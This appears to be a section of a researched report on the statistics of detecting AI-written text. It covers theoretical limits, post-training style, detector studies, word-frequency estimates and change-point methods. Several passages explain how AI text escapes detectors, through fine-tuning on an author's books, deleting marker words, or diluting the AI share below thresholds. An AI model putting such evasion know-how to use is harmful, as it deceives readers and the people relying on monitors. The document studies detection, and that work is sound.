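If the KL divergence for a whole passage is 0.02, T is at most 0.1, and no detector can have an AUROC above about 0.6. But for a passage of 300 tokens, a KL divergence that low requires an excess loss of only about 0.00007 per token. With an excess of 0.01 per token, the KL divergence is 3 and the inequality gives T ≤ 1.22, which is no limit because T cannot exceed 1. A model can therefore predict each token almost as well as possible and still write long passages that a good detector could recognize.

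Nobody knows the excess loss for real language, because nobody knows H. A loss of 2 per token could be 1.99 of unavoidable unpredictability plus 0.01 of error, or 1.5 plus 0.5. A falling loss on human text shows that the divergence is shrinking, but not how much is left.

### A guarantee for the next k tokens

Cao and Vempala prove a more useful guarantee for short stretches of text. Suppose someone cuts off a real document at a random point and has the model write the next k tokens. A distinguisher is a program that reads the real opening followed by either the model's k tokens or the document's own, and outputs 1 if the continuation looks like the model's and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is the probability that it outputs 1 on the model's continuation minus the probability that it outputs 1 on the real one, averaged over all stopping points.

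The advantage is a detector's power minus its false positive rate, so a cap on the advantage limits a detector just as a small T does. The setting also resembles a common kind of mixed document, in which a person writes the opening and an AI continues it.

The theorem, from December 2025, covers any window length k and any advantage ε above zero. It shows that minimizing next-token loss can produce a model whose continuations no distinguisher below a chosen size can recognize with an advantage greater than ε. The proof rests on a method called boosting, which uses a distinguisher to improve the model:

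1. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 for 30% of the model's continuations and 10% of the real ones. Its advantage, α, is 0.2.
2. Build a new model that makes the suspicious continuations less likely. Multiply their probabilities by e^(−α), which is about 0.82 here, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new model writes suspicious continuations about 26% of the time instead of 30%.
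3. Do this for separate blocks of k tokens throughout the document. Cao and Vempala show that the loss falls by at least α²/(4k) per token.
4. The new model is only slightly larger than the old one, because it needs room for the distinguisher and some extra machinery to apply it.

Suppose that a developer has found the lowest loss possible for a given model size, and that a slightly larger size would lower it by less than ε²/(4k). Then no distinguisher of the chosen size can have an advantage above ε. If one did, boosting would produce a slightly larger model that lowers the loss by more than is possible at that size. The developer doesn't need to find a distinguisher or even know what differences it might detect.

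Few model sizes fail this condition, because the loss can't fall below zero and so can drop by as much as ε²/(4k) only a limited number of times as models grow. Cao and Vempala show that a size picked at random from a large enough range meets the condition with at least 90% probability. The required model size grows with k and with the size of the distinguisher, but not with document length. It also grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted advantage can require a model 16 times as large.

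### What the theorem assumes

The proof is for recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and update a running memory. Most current language models are transformers, which have a different design. Similar reasoning might work for them, but Cao and Vempala do not prove that it does.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest loss any network of the given size could achieve on the entire distribution of training text. Real developers have a finite sample of text, and their training methods may stop short of the minimum. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the critical difference in loss is only 0.000025 per token. If training misses the minimum by more than that, the guarantee no longer applies, though the output might still be hard to detect.

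Another difficulty is that the model in the theorem has a manageable size, but its running time can grow exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala give the example of documents that state a large number followed by its prime factors. A person can easily write one by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A language model that has just read the large number has to factor it, which computer scientists believe is infeasible for big enough numbers. A small distinguisher can detect wrong factors by multiplying them. Any practical model would therefore fail on this text, and could also fail wherever an answer is much easier to check than to produce.

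The guarantee covers only distinguishers below a certain size that look at k new tokens at a time. A detector that is larger or reads a longer stretch might do better. Small advantages can also add up over many independent continuations from the same source, as in the counting test described earlier.

Finally, the theorem compares the model with its training text, which is a mixture of many writers and may include AI text. A model could match that mixture without matching any one person. The opening would give the model some information about how a particular person writes, but perhaps not much.

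### Post-training gives assistants a recognizable style

None of this applies directly to a typical chatbot. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers and then, often, on people's judgments of which answers are better. The model therefore learns to produce answers that score well, in addition to learning to predict human text.

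Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF*, studied one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In their version, the model is trained to maximize

reward = predicted rating − β × KL

where the KL divergence is measured from the same model before this stage, and β sets how heavily to penalize it. This penalty stops the model from changing too much, but it doesn't pull the model towards human writing in general. The earlier version had already learned from example answers, and in one of the two tasks, another AI system had written those examples. Xu and Zubiaga applied the method to Llama-7B, a 2023 base model from Meta. Its answers became longer, more repetitive and easier to detect.

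Base and post-trained models can be compared fairly only if they write the same kind of text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) took openings from human-written scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. For each opening, they collected three continuations: the original human one, one from a base model, and one from the post-trained version of the same model. They kept AI continuations only if their length was within 20% of the human one, and screened out garbled text from the base models.

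Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Every other detector except Fast-DetectGPT also flagged post-trained text more often. Anand and colleagues consider Fast-DetectGPT unreliable here because it flagged more of the human text.

They also measured how much of each continuation appeared word for word in a large collection of public text from before 2023. In all five genres, human continuations overlapped most, followed by those from base models and then those from post-trained models. This is weaker evidence than the detector results, since a base model could get a high overlap by repeating memorized phrases.

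Base models continued the opening text, while post-trained models received it in a chat message with an instruction to begin their response with it. To check whether this mattered, Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models identical plain-text prompts. Post-training still raised Pangram-style flag rates by 31, 51 and 90 percentage points, so the prompt format explains only part of the difference in flag rates. The experiment can't show which component of post-training is responsible.

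*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong et al., 2026) found a similar gap when models continued human-written openings. On average, GPTZero and Pangram rated continuations by the Llama-3-8B base model as 96.7% and 98.8% likely to be human, but those by its post-trained version as only 30.3% and 17.1% likely.

These results help explain why commercial detectors can work well on assistants even if text from base models is getting closer to human text. The detectors seem to detect, in large part, the style of an assistant. That style could become stronger or weaker as developers change their post-training, regardless of how the model's ability to predict human text changes. However, the experiments used open models. Outside researchers can't make the same comparison for many leading assistants because the developers don't release the base models.

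### Base-model text can still be detectable

A commercial detector may flag little of a base model's text only because it uses the wrong features, so a low flag rate puts no upper limit on T and does not show that the model writes like a person.

There is some evidence that AI text is becoming indistinguishable from human text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) presents DivEye, a research detector that examines how predictability varies within a passage. A small language model calculates each token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose four tokens in one passage have surprisals of 1, 1, 6 and 1, and four in another have 2, 2, 3 and 2. Both sets average 2.25, but the first has a sudden spike. DivEye summarizes such patterns in nine numbers, including the spread of the surprisals and how abruptly they change from one token to the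 next. A classifier then learns which patterns are typical of human text and which are typical of AI text.

Basani and Chen tested DivEye on eight versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. DivEye's accuracy was 97.33% on the base model's text and higher on text from the post-trained versions, reaching 100% for some. This is consistent with Anand and colleagues' view that post-training makes text easier to detect, but here the base model's text was also easy to detect.

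The detector had trained on text from the same eight versions, an advantage that Pangram and GPTZero probably lacked. Basani and Chen used three-quarters of their data for training and the rest for testing. Their collection was also small, at 600 texts. A quarter of that is 150, and 97.33% of 150 is 146, so the difference between the base model and a perfect score may be four texts.

It is also unclear what DivEye detected. The texts covered several subjects and sampling settings, and some of those settings make a model produce likely words more often than its own probabilities would. Text produced that way differs from what the model learned to write, and the theorem does not cover it. Differences in subject or format may also have helped DivEye, because Basani and Chen don't describe matching the human and AI texts by their openings, as Anand and colleagues did. In a broader test with many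 subjects and models, DivEye identified 83% of AI texts but only 74% of human texts, and a false positive rate of 26% would be far too high to justify accusing anyone.

In another test, the same model both wrote the text and calculated its surprisals, which can cause detectors that rely on average predictability to fail. DivEye still caught 98.8% of texts by GPT-2-XL, 98.2% by Falcon-7B and 96.1% by Llama-3.1-8B. Basani and Chen don't give the false positive rates for this test, but the results suggest that the way predictability varies through a text carries information missing from the average.

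The evidence on base models is mixed. Commercial detectors mostly miss their text, but a detector trained on the right examples can find much of it, at least under favourable conditions. The most informative experiment would be to train a new detector on human continuations and base-model continuations matched by opening, length and subject, with the model's text sampled from its unaltered probabilities. High accuracy would show that base-model text still differs from human text.

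### Training a model on one author's books

After post-training, a user can fine-tune an assistant, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text. If that collection is human writing, the model may lose some of its assistant style.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested this with literary prose. They chose 50 award-winning authors and asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate them in excerpts of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed description of the new excerpt's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This produced 150 human and 150 AI excerpts.

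For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They bought the books, divided them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's original words, leaving out the passages that the human writers had been asked to imitate. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, and the researchers checked that these excerpts did not copy long stretches from the books.

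Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts by ordinary, prompted models but only 3% of those by fine-tuned models. It flagged none of the human excerpts. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 91% for the prompted models to zero for the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned figures come from 30 excerpts, so 3% is one excerpt, and Pangram's long-run rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. The prompted group also included two AI systems and 20 authors that were not in the fine-tuned group. Neither the small sample nor the difference between the groups would explain more than a small part of Pangram's 94-point fall.

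Fine-tuning helped the models escape detection and also improved how readers judged their writing. In blind comparisons, readers with creative-writing training strongly preferred the human excerpts to those by prompted models. The researchers estimated that, after fine-tuning, these readers would choose the AI excerpt 74% of the time for its likeness to the author's style and 58% of the time for its quality. Their analysis also suggests that clichés accounted for some of the link between a high detector score and readers' dislike of prompted text, but almost none of it after fine-tuning.

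One would expect this if detectors recognize assistant style and further training on human text removes it. But Chakrabarty and colleagues used existing detectors, which may not have been trained on text from models like these. They did not test whether a new detector trained on the fine-tuned models' writing could find other differences.

The result also complicates the use of writing profiles, because a person could fine-tune a model on the same earlier work used to build the profile. In the study, fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. Most people have written much less than a professional novelist, and the researchers did not test imitations of students or office workers. Still, the amount of training text made little difference to readers' preferences within the range they tested.

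### People are picking up AI habits

Human and AI text can also become more alike because people change how they write. This is hard to show from documents, since an AI may have written the words that look like a new human habit.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared more than 37,000 language-technology papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Authors increasingly chose formal words, such as "utilize" instead of "use". When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 passages from older papers, it made similar changes. This links the trend to AI, but doesn't distinguish authors who pasted in AI text from authors who had started to write that way themselves.

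How much AI changes people's writing probably depends on how they use it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which essays by heavy AI users formed a tight cluster, apart from the more varied essays of people without access to AI. Participants who only asked an AI for advice or information wrote essays closer to those written without AI. The heavy users' essays show the effect of adding AI text to a document, which is different from a person learning to write like an AI.

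Unscripted speech offers cleaner evidence because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 825,000 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous conversation. The researchers first found which words ChatGPT tended to add when it edited human text. For each word, they then estimated how often speakers would have used it without ChatGPT, based on a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

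In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was around 30% in education and business podcasts, 9% in a general sample, and absent in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. The researchers can't rule out every other cause, but they found no similar rise when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates.

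They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For certain things, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The effect was large, but the test came only minutes after the game, so it does not show how long such habits last.

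*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller podcast study, found a weaker trend in 22.1 million words of conversation from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and 6 less common. The average increase was roughly 23%, while synonyms of these words showed no significant change. But this average gives rare words almost as much weight as common ones. Combined use of the 20 words rose by only 4%, from about 214 per million words before 2022 to 223 afterwards. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift.

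These changes are far too small to hide AI text by themselves. In the same data, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or one extra use in about 730,000 words. No detector could measure that increase in a single report. People may also be adopting sentence structures or ways of arguing, which could matter more, but these studies measured individual words.

### Writers also drop words that give AI away

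Use of a word can fall once it becomes known as a sign of AI. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked word use in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million scientific papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and similar words became much more common after ChatGPT appeared, then began to decline around April 2024, shortly after researchers had publicly identified them as typical of AI text. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. It is an ordinary word in science and had received less attention as a sign of AI, so authors had less reason to avoid it.

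Other researchers had attributed the decline to a new model, GPT-4o. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for GPT-4o to have caused it, since OpenAI released that model in May 2024. They think authors were deleting the suspicious words or choosing AI suggestions that didn't contain them. A newer model could still have contributed to the later part of the decline.

Speech followed a similar course. Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" peaked in podcasts around the middle of 2024 and later fell below its expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in the general sample. Speakers may have avoided the word as they became more aware of it, but GPT-4o became freely available at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the fall. Other words that ChatGPT favoured, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than expected.

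Both trends make a list of marker words less useful. A word becomes weaker evidence of AI as people adopt it in their own writing. Its absence also becomes weaker evidence of a human author if AI users delete it. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four known markers while revising abstracts, it used them less often but still used them.

Writers seem less likely to notice changes in very common words. "Is" and "are" have continued to decline in scientific abstracts, which Geng and Trotta attribute to the growing influence of AI. They recommend using common words to measure that influence across many papers, but such small shifts in frequency are weak evidence of who wrote any one abstract.

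## How much AI text must a document contain before it can be detected?

Human passages in a mixed document weaken the evidence of AI writing. If the AI share falls by half, a monitor needs about four times as much text to detect it.

### The dilution calculation

Suppose a monitor must classify a document of n sentences as either entirely human or a mixture of human and AI text. In a mixture, each sentence comes from the AI with probability ε, the expected AI share, and otherwise from the person. The sentences are independent, and the monitor has the exact probabilities that the person and the AI would each write any given sentence, which is more information than any real monitor has.

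Let P(s) be the probability that the person writes sentence s, and Q(s) the probability that the AI does. A sentence in the mixed document has probability (1 − ε)P(s) + εQ(s). This differs from the human probability by

ε × (Q(s) − P(s))

so mixing shrinks every difference between the two sources to ε times its old size. The total variation distance per sentence shrinks by the same factor. In the earlier example of sentence openings, an AI share of 10% raises the use of "However" only from 30% to 33%, and the distance falls from 0.3 to 0.03.

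How much text this requires depends on another measure of difference, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = sum over all s of (Q(s) − P(s))² / P(s)

χ² is zero when the two sources are identical, and large when the AI often writes things that people rarely write. For the sentence openings, it is 0.3²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.3 + 0 = 0.48. Because the difference is squared, mixing in AI text at a share of ε multiplies χ² by ε². At an AI share of 10%, χ² falls from 0.48 to 0.0048.

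The connection with detection takes three steps:

1. Score each sentence by its likelihood ratio minus one, Q(s)/P(s) − 1. Human sentences then average 0, with a variance of χ². Sentences from the mixed document average εχ².
2. Add up the scores. The mixed document's total is higher than a human document's by nεχ² on average, while chance moves the total by about √(nχ²).
3. Divide the first quantity by the second. The AI text raises the total by ε√(nχ²) standard deviations.

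Detection is reliable only when that last number is well above 1, so n·ε²·χ² must be large. When ε is small, this total carries nearly the same information as the likelihood ratio for the whole document, so no other test can do much better. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a similar trade-off applies to one kind of watermarked text after people have edited it.

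### What the formula implies for real lengths

A χ² of 0.25, for example, is a weak signal. If sentence scores followed bell curves, AI sentences would average about half a standard deviation above human ones, and a detector that scored one sentence at a time would have an AUROC of about 0.63.

A false positive rate of 5% requires a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the human average. For 90% power, the mixed document's average must be another 1.28 standard deviations above that threshold. So ε√(nχ²) must reach about 2.93, and the smallest detectable share is roughly 5.85/√n.

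| Sentences in the document | Smallest detectable AI share | Number of AI sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 19% | 185 |
| 10,000 | 6% | 585 |

These figures are approximate because the formula treats total scores as bell curves and assumes that ε is small, and 59% is not small. The formula also assumes that sentences' scores are independent. In the earlier example, where any two sentences' scores had a correlation of 0.1, a document of any length provided no more evidence than 10 independent sentences. With χ² = 0.25 in that example, a monitor that relied on the total score could not reach this standard even if the AI had written the whole document.

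As a document gets longer, the share of its sentences that AI can write without being detected falls, but the number of such sentences rises with the square root of the document's length. A document 100 times as long can contain ten times as many undetected AI sentences. The number matters more than the share when the concern is harm, because one sentence can be enough to mislead a reader.

### Rare but strong signals

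The square law applies when all the AI sentences are slightly unusual, but not when a few of them are very unusual. Suppose one AI sentence in 50 contains a phrase that no person would write, such as a chatbot's offer to revise its own answer. A single such phrase is enough to detect AI text. About 115 AI sentences give a 90% chance of at least one, whether the document has 1,000 sentences or 10,000. In the 10,000-sentence document, 115 sentences is a share of about 1.2%, well below the 6% in the table. In this case, halving the AI share only doubles the document length needed.

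χ² is infinite here because P(s) is zero for the telltale phrase, so the formula says nothing useful. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, use the squared Hellinger distance instead, which adds up (√P(s) − √M(s))² over all sentences, where M is the mixture. It never exceeds 2. Detection becomes reliable when this distance is much larger than 1/n and hopeless when it is much smaller. For slight differences the distance is about ε²χ²/4, which gives back the square law. For a phrase that people never use, it is about ε times the fraction of AI sentences containing the phrase, which gives the simple proportion.

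### Finding a few unusual sentences

Most real signals probably fall between these extremes, since people do occasionally write nearly anything an AI would. Statisticians have studied this middle case in detail. In the standard model, human sentences have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and AI sentences follow the same curve shifted up by μ. The AI share and the shift are written as

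ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n)

A larger β means fewer AI sentences. With β = 1/2, a document of n sentences contains √n AI sentences, or 100 out of 10,000, and with β = 1 it contains one. A larger r makes each AI sentence stand out more, and at r = 1 it scores about as high as the most extreme of n human sentences.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, restate a detection boundary that the statistician Yuri Ingster had derived:

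- r* = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r* = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

As n grows, some test's error rates both approach zero if r is above r*, but every test's performance approaches chance if r is below it. For 40 AI sentences in 10,000, the boundary corresponds to a shift of about 1.35 standard deviations. This is a rough guide because the theorem describes very large n, and Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary may need enormous samples.

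Averaging the sentence scores works poorly in this range. If 50 of 10,000 sentences are from an AI and μ is 2.5, the document's average score rises by 0.0125, or 1.25 standard errors. A test with a 5% false positive rate would catch this only about a third of the time. The difference is clearer in the number of sentences that score above 3.5. A human document of this length would have about 2.3 of them by chance, while the mixed document should have about 10.

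The higher criticism test looks for an excess of this kind. Its name comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring the excess in standard deviations:

HC(α) = √n × (fraction of sentences significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

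The psychologist's 11 results give an HC of −0.4. In the example of 50 AI sentences, a score above 3.5 corresponds to α = 0.00023, which gives an HC of about 5.2. Donoho and Jin's version calculates HC at many levels of α and keeps the largest value, so the monitor doesn't need to know the AI share or the shift in advance. This version needs a higher threshold for HC, because the largest of many values is often high by chance.

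Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary. Averaging the scores fails when fewer than about √n of a document's n sentences are AI-written. A test that uses only the highest score does as well as higher criticism when there are fewer than about n^(1/4) AI sentences, or 10 in 10,000, but needs a stronger signal when there are more. Cai and Wu extend the result to signals that vary in strength. No test works if the AI sentences are both few and only slightly unusual.

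In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) applied higher criticism to real documents to detect human sentences in AI text. They describe detecting AI sentences in human text as the mirror image of this problem. They measured how predictable each sentence was to a small language model, compared it with known AI sentences of the same length, and used higher criticism to combine the results. At a 5% false positive rate, the method had some power to detect human sentences in articles as short as 50 sentences with 10% human text.

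They also had a person edit 18 AI-written biographies of 51 to 80 sentences, changing between 10% and 29% of each. With the better of two scoring models, the test flagged 12 of the edited versions. It also flagged 3 of the 18 unedited versions, when about one would be expected at a 5% false alarm rate. The sample is too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance or poor calibration.

### Detecting, estimating and naming

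A monitor may detect that a document contains AI text without being able to measure how much there is or locate it. In the document with 50 AI sentences, about 10 sentences score above 3.5, and about 8 of those are from the AI. Estimating the total of 50 from those 8 requires knowing that only 16% of AI sentences score that high. If half of them did, the same 8 would imply just 16 AI sentences. Even with the right percentage, chance variation in the count leaves an estimate of roughly 50 plus or minus 20. Without that percentage, the count shows only that there are probably at least a handful of AI sentences.

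When it is impossible to detect whether a document contains AI text, it is also impossible to reliably estimate the share of AI text in it. As *Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures* points out, a reliable estimate of the share would also show whether the share is zero.

Identifying which sentences are AI-written is harder still. If the monitor flags every sentence that scores above 3.5, most of the flagged sentences are AI-written, but it misses 42 of the 50 AI sentences. If the cut-off is 2.5, it finds 25 of them but also wrongly flags about 62 human sentences. To find most of the AI sentences with few mistakes, the monitor needs a cut-off that typical AI sentences exceed, and fewer human sentences than AI sentences must exceed it. In the standard model this requires r > β, which is a much stricter condition than r > r*.

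| AI sentences among 10,000 | Shift needed to detect that some exist | Shift needed to name most of them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Kashtan and Kipnis's method lists the sentences that contributed most to a high score, but they present these only as candidates for a closer look. They note that a standard procedure for limiting false accusations can return an empty list for a document that higher criticism correctly flags. Contiguous AI passages are easier to find than scattered sentences because a monitor can pool evidence from neighbouring sentences.

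### Estimates across thousands of documents

The dilution formula also applies to a collection, with documents in place of sentences. If each AI-assisted abstract differed from human ones by χ² = 0.25, 100,000 abstracts would be enough to detect AI use at a rate of about 2%. Researchers can therefore measure AI use across a field from differences too small to show whether any single paper used AI.

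Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of excess deaths in the pandemic. They collected 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each of 26,657 words, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it, then compared this with the actual share. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. If nothing else raised the word's use, AI helped write at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts.

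Grouping words raises this lower bound, because an AI-assisted abstract that lacks one marker word may contain another. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues concluded that AI systems had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. New research topics are unlikely to explain the excess, because nearly all the excess words in 2024 were related to style, whereas those in the pandemic years were nearly all related to subject matter, such as "remdesivir".

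A lower bound can be far below the truth. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to tighten it. Let h be the fraction of human papers that contain a marker word, a the fraction of AI-assisted papers that do, and ε the fraction of papers that are AI-assisted. The fraction of all papers with the word is then

q = (1 − ε)h + εa

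which rearranges to ε = (q − h)/(a − h). The trend before 2023 supplies h, but nobody can observe a. Since a can't exceed 1, ε must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 points, but the new bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues then enlarged the set of words until nearly every paper contained at least one. This brings a close to 1, so they treat the bound as an estimate. If the set grows too large, nearly every human paper also contains a marker and the estimate becomes unstable, so they discarded sets with a standard error above 2.5 points. In simulations of 100,000 documents with a known share, the method was never off by more than 2 points.

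Researchers applied a detection method to 1.19 million full papers from an open-access biomedical archive. By December 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance. One edited passage is enough for a paper to count, so the second figure doesn't mean that AI wrote 89% of the text. For example, 54% of methods sections showed signs of AI when the researchers analysed them whole, but only 32% did when they analysed a random 255-word excerpt from each.

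None of this can identify which papers had AI help, as Kobak and colleagues say of their own method. "These" occurs in a third of human abstracts, so even if every AI-assisted abstract contained it, finding it would multiply the odds of AI assistance by only 3. More conspicuous habits have the same limitation. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found "rather than" about seven times as often per thousand words in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019, but they could not tell how much of any given paper an AI wrote.

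### What the word counts assume about people

Both biomedical studies assume that without AI, people's use of these words would have followed its earlier trend. They therefore count people who have adopted AI words in their own writing as AI users, and miss AI users who delete those words. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge both effects and expect them to be smaller than the effect of AI editing, but they say the assumption gets weaker with each year after 2022.

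More data can't correct an error of this kind, and the tightened estimate is sensitive to it. With one word set, 95% of papers from 2025 contained a marker, and the estimated share of AI-assisted papers was 68%. These figures imply that about 84% of human papers were expected to contain a marker. If changes in human writing had raised that to 90%, the estimate would drop to 50%. A publisher's survey from mid-2025 offers some independent support for a high figure, since over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

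### Counting flagged newspaper articles

Another approach is to run a detector on every document and count the flags. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector, Pangram, labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, for a total of 9.1%. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker.

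The equation for marker words applies here too, with the detector's false positive rate as h and its power as a. To check the false positive rate, Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost no one could have used ChatGPT. It flagged five of them, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flags in the main collection would be false positives. Missed articles probably matter more. If Pangram caught 80% of AI-assisted articles, the true share would be about 11%. Pangram is most likely to miss lightly edited articles.

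This method needs no forecast of word trends, but it assumes that the detector flags human writing from 2025 as rarely as it flags human writing from before ChatGPT. The check also used opinion pieces from three national newspapers, while most of the collection was local and regional news. A 1% false positive rate in local news would lower the estimate by about a percentage point, which would not change the conclusion that AI use is common.

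An individual reporter has less protection. Russell and colleagues make no claim about who wrote any particular article, and their figures support this caution. Pangram flagged 0.71% of 10,129 news articles from the three national papers, or about 72. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, about 10 of those flags are wrong, or one in seven. If it is 0.001%, the rate that Pangram's maker reports for news, probably none are.

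## Can a monitor find where the author changes?

A monitor that can't identify individual AI sentences may still be able to locate longer AI passages by pooling the scores of neighbouring sentences and looking for the change point between authors. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, at first to detect faults in factory production. Their methods assume that each stretch has one author, so they don't suit text that an AI has edited throughout, which has no boundary between authors.

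### Comparing the two sides of a cut

Li and colleagues adapted these methods to documents written by people and AI. A detector first scores each sentence separately, which turns the document into a list of numbers. If a person wrote the first part and an AI the rest, the scores should vary around a low average and then around a higher one. The monitor tries every possible cut and compares the average scores on either side of it.

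The largest difference between averages is not always the best evidence, because one side may contain only a sentence or two. The CUSUM statistic (short for "cumulative sum") corrects for this:

CUSUM = √(ab / (a + b)) × |left average − right average|

where a and b are the numbers of sentences to the left and right of the cut. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, CUSUM is the difference between the averages measured in standard errors.

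Suppose eight sentences score 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. The averages differ most if the cut falls just before the last sentence, with 1 on the left and 3 on the right. But the right-hand average comes from a single sentence, so the CUSUM is only 1.87. A cut in the middle gives averages of 0.5 and 2 and a CUSUM of 2.12, the highest of the seven possible cuts. The monitor reports a boundary there if 2.12 is above its threshold. In their experiments, Li and colleagues set the threshold to the square root of ln N, where N is the number of sentences, which is 1.44 for eight sentences. The boundary's exact position is much less certain than its existence, because cuts after the third and sixth sentences have CUSUMs almost as high, at 2.01 and 2.04.

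Comparing two parts of one document gives some protection to honest writers whose style is unusually predictable, because subtracting one part's average score from the other's cancels out anything that raises every sentence's score equally. The comparison still fails when a person writes much like the AI, because both parts then score alike. Other changes can also look like a change of author. An essay that moves from a personal story to a summary of regulations may become more predictable at that point, even if one person wrote both parts.

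### Searching for several boundaries

When a document has more than one boundary, the score differences between the two sides of a cut can cancel. Suppose a document has ten human sentences, ten AI sentences and ten more human sentences, and AI sentences score g higher on average. A cut in the middle leaves five AI sentences on each side, so the expected difference between the two sides' average scores is zero. The best cut is at either true boundary, where the expected CUSUM is only about 1.3g. If the monitor looks at the first 20 sentences alone, a cut at the true boundary gives an expected CUSUM of about 2.2g.

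Li and colleagues therefore use a procedure called narrowest-over-threshold search:

1. Choose many stretches of the document at random (200 in their experiments).
2. Find the cut with the highest CUSUM in each stretch.
3. Discard every stretch whose highest CUSUM is below the threshold.
4. Take the shortest remaining stretch and place a boundary at its best cut. A short stretch is less likely to contain a second boundary.
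5. Repeat the search separately on each side of that boundary, until no stretch exceeds the threshold.

The boundary search divides the document into segments but doesn't identify their authors. The monitor then scores each segment, sorts the segments into two groups, and labels the higher-scoring group as AI. If two neighbouring segments get the same label, the cut between them doesn't count as a change of author. If the search finds no boundary, the monitor judges the document as a whole.

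Li and colleagues also developed a weighted version of the CUSUM formula, because a four-word sentence gives a much noisier score than a forty-word one. Each sentence has a weight, w, so weighted averages replace the ordinary averages, and the total weights on each side replace a and b. In theory, the best weight is one divided by the variance of the sentence's score. If that variance is inversely proportional to length, a forty-word sentence should count ten times as much as a four-word one. In practice, they got their best results by weighting sentences by the square of their length, which makes the forty-word sentence count a hundred times as much.

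### How precisely scores can place a boundary

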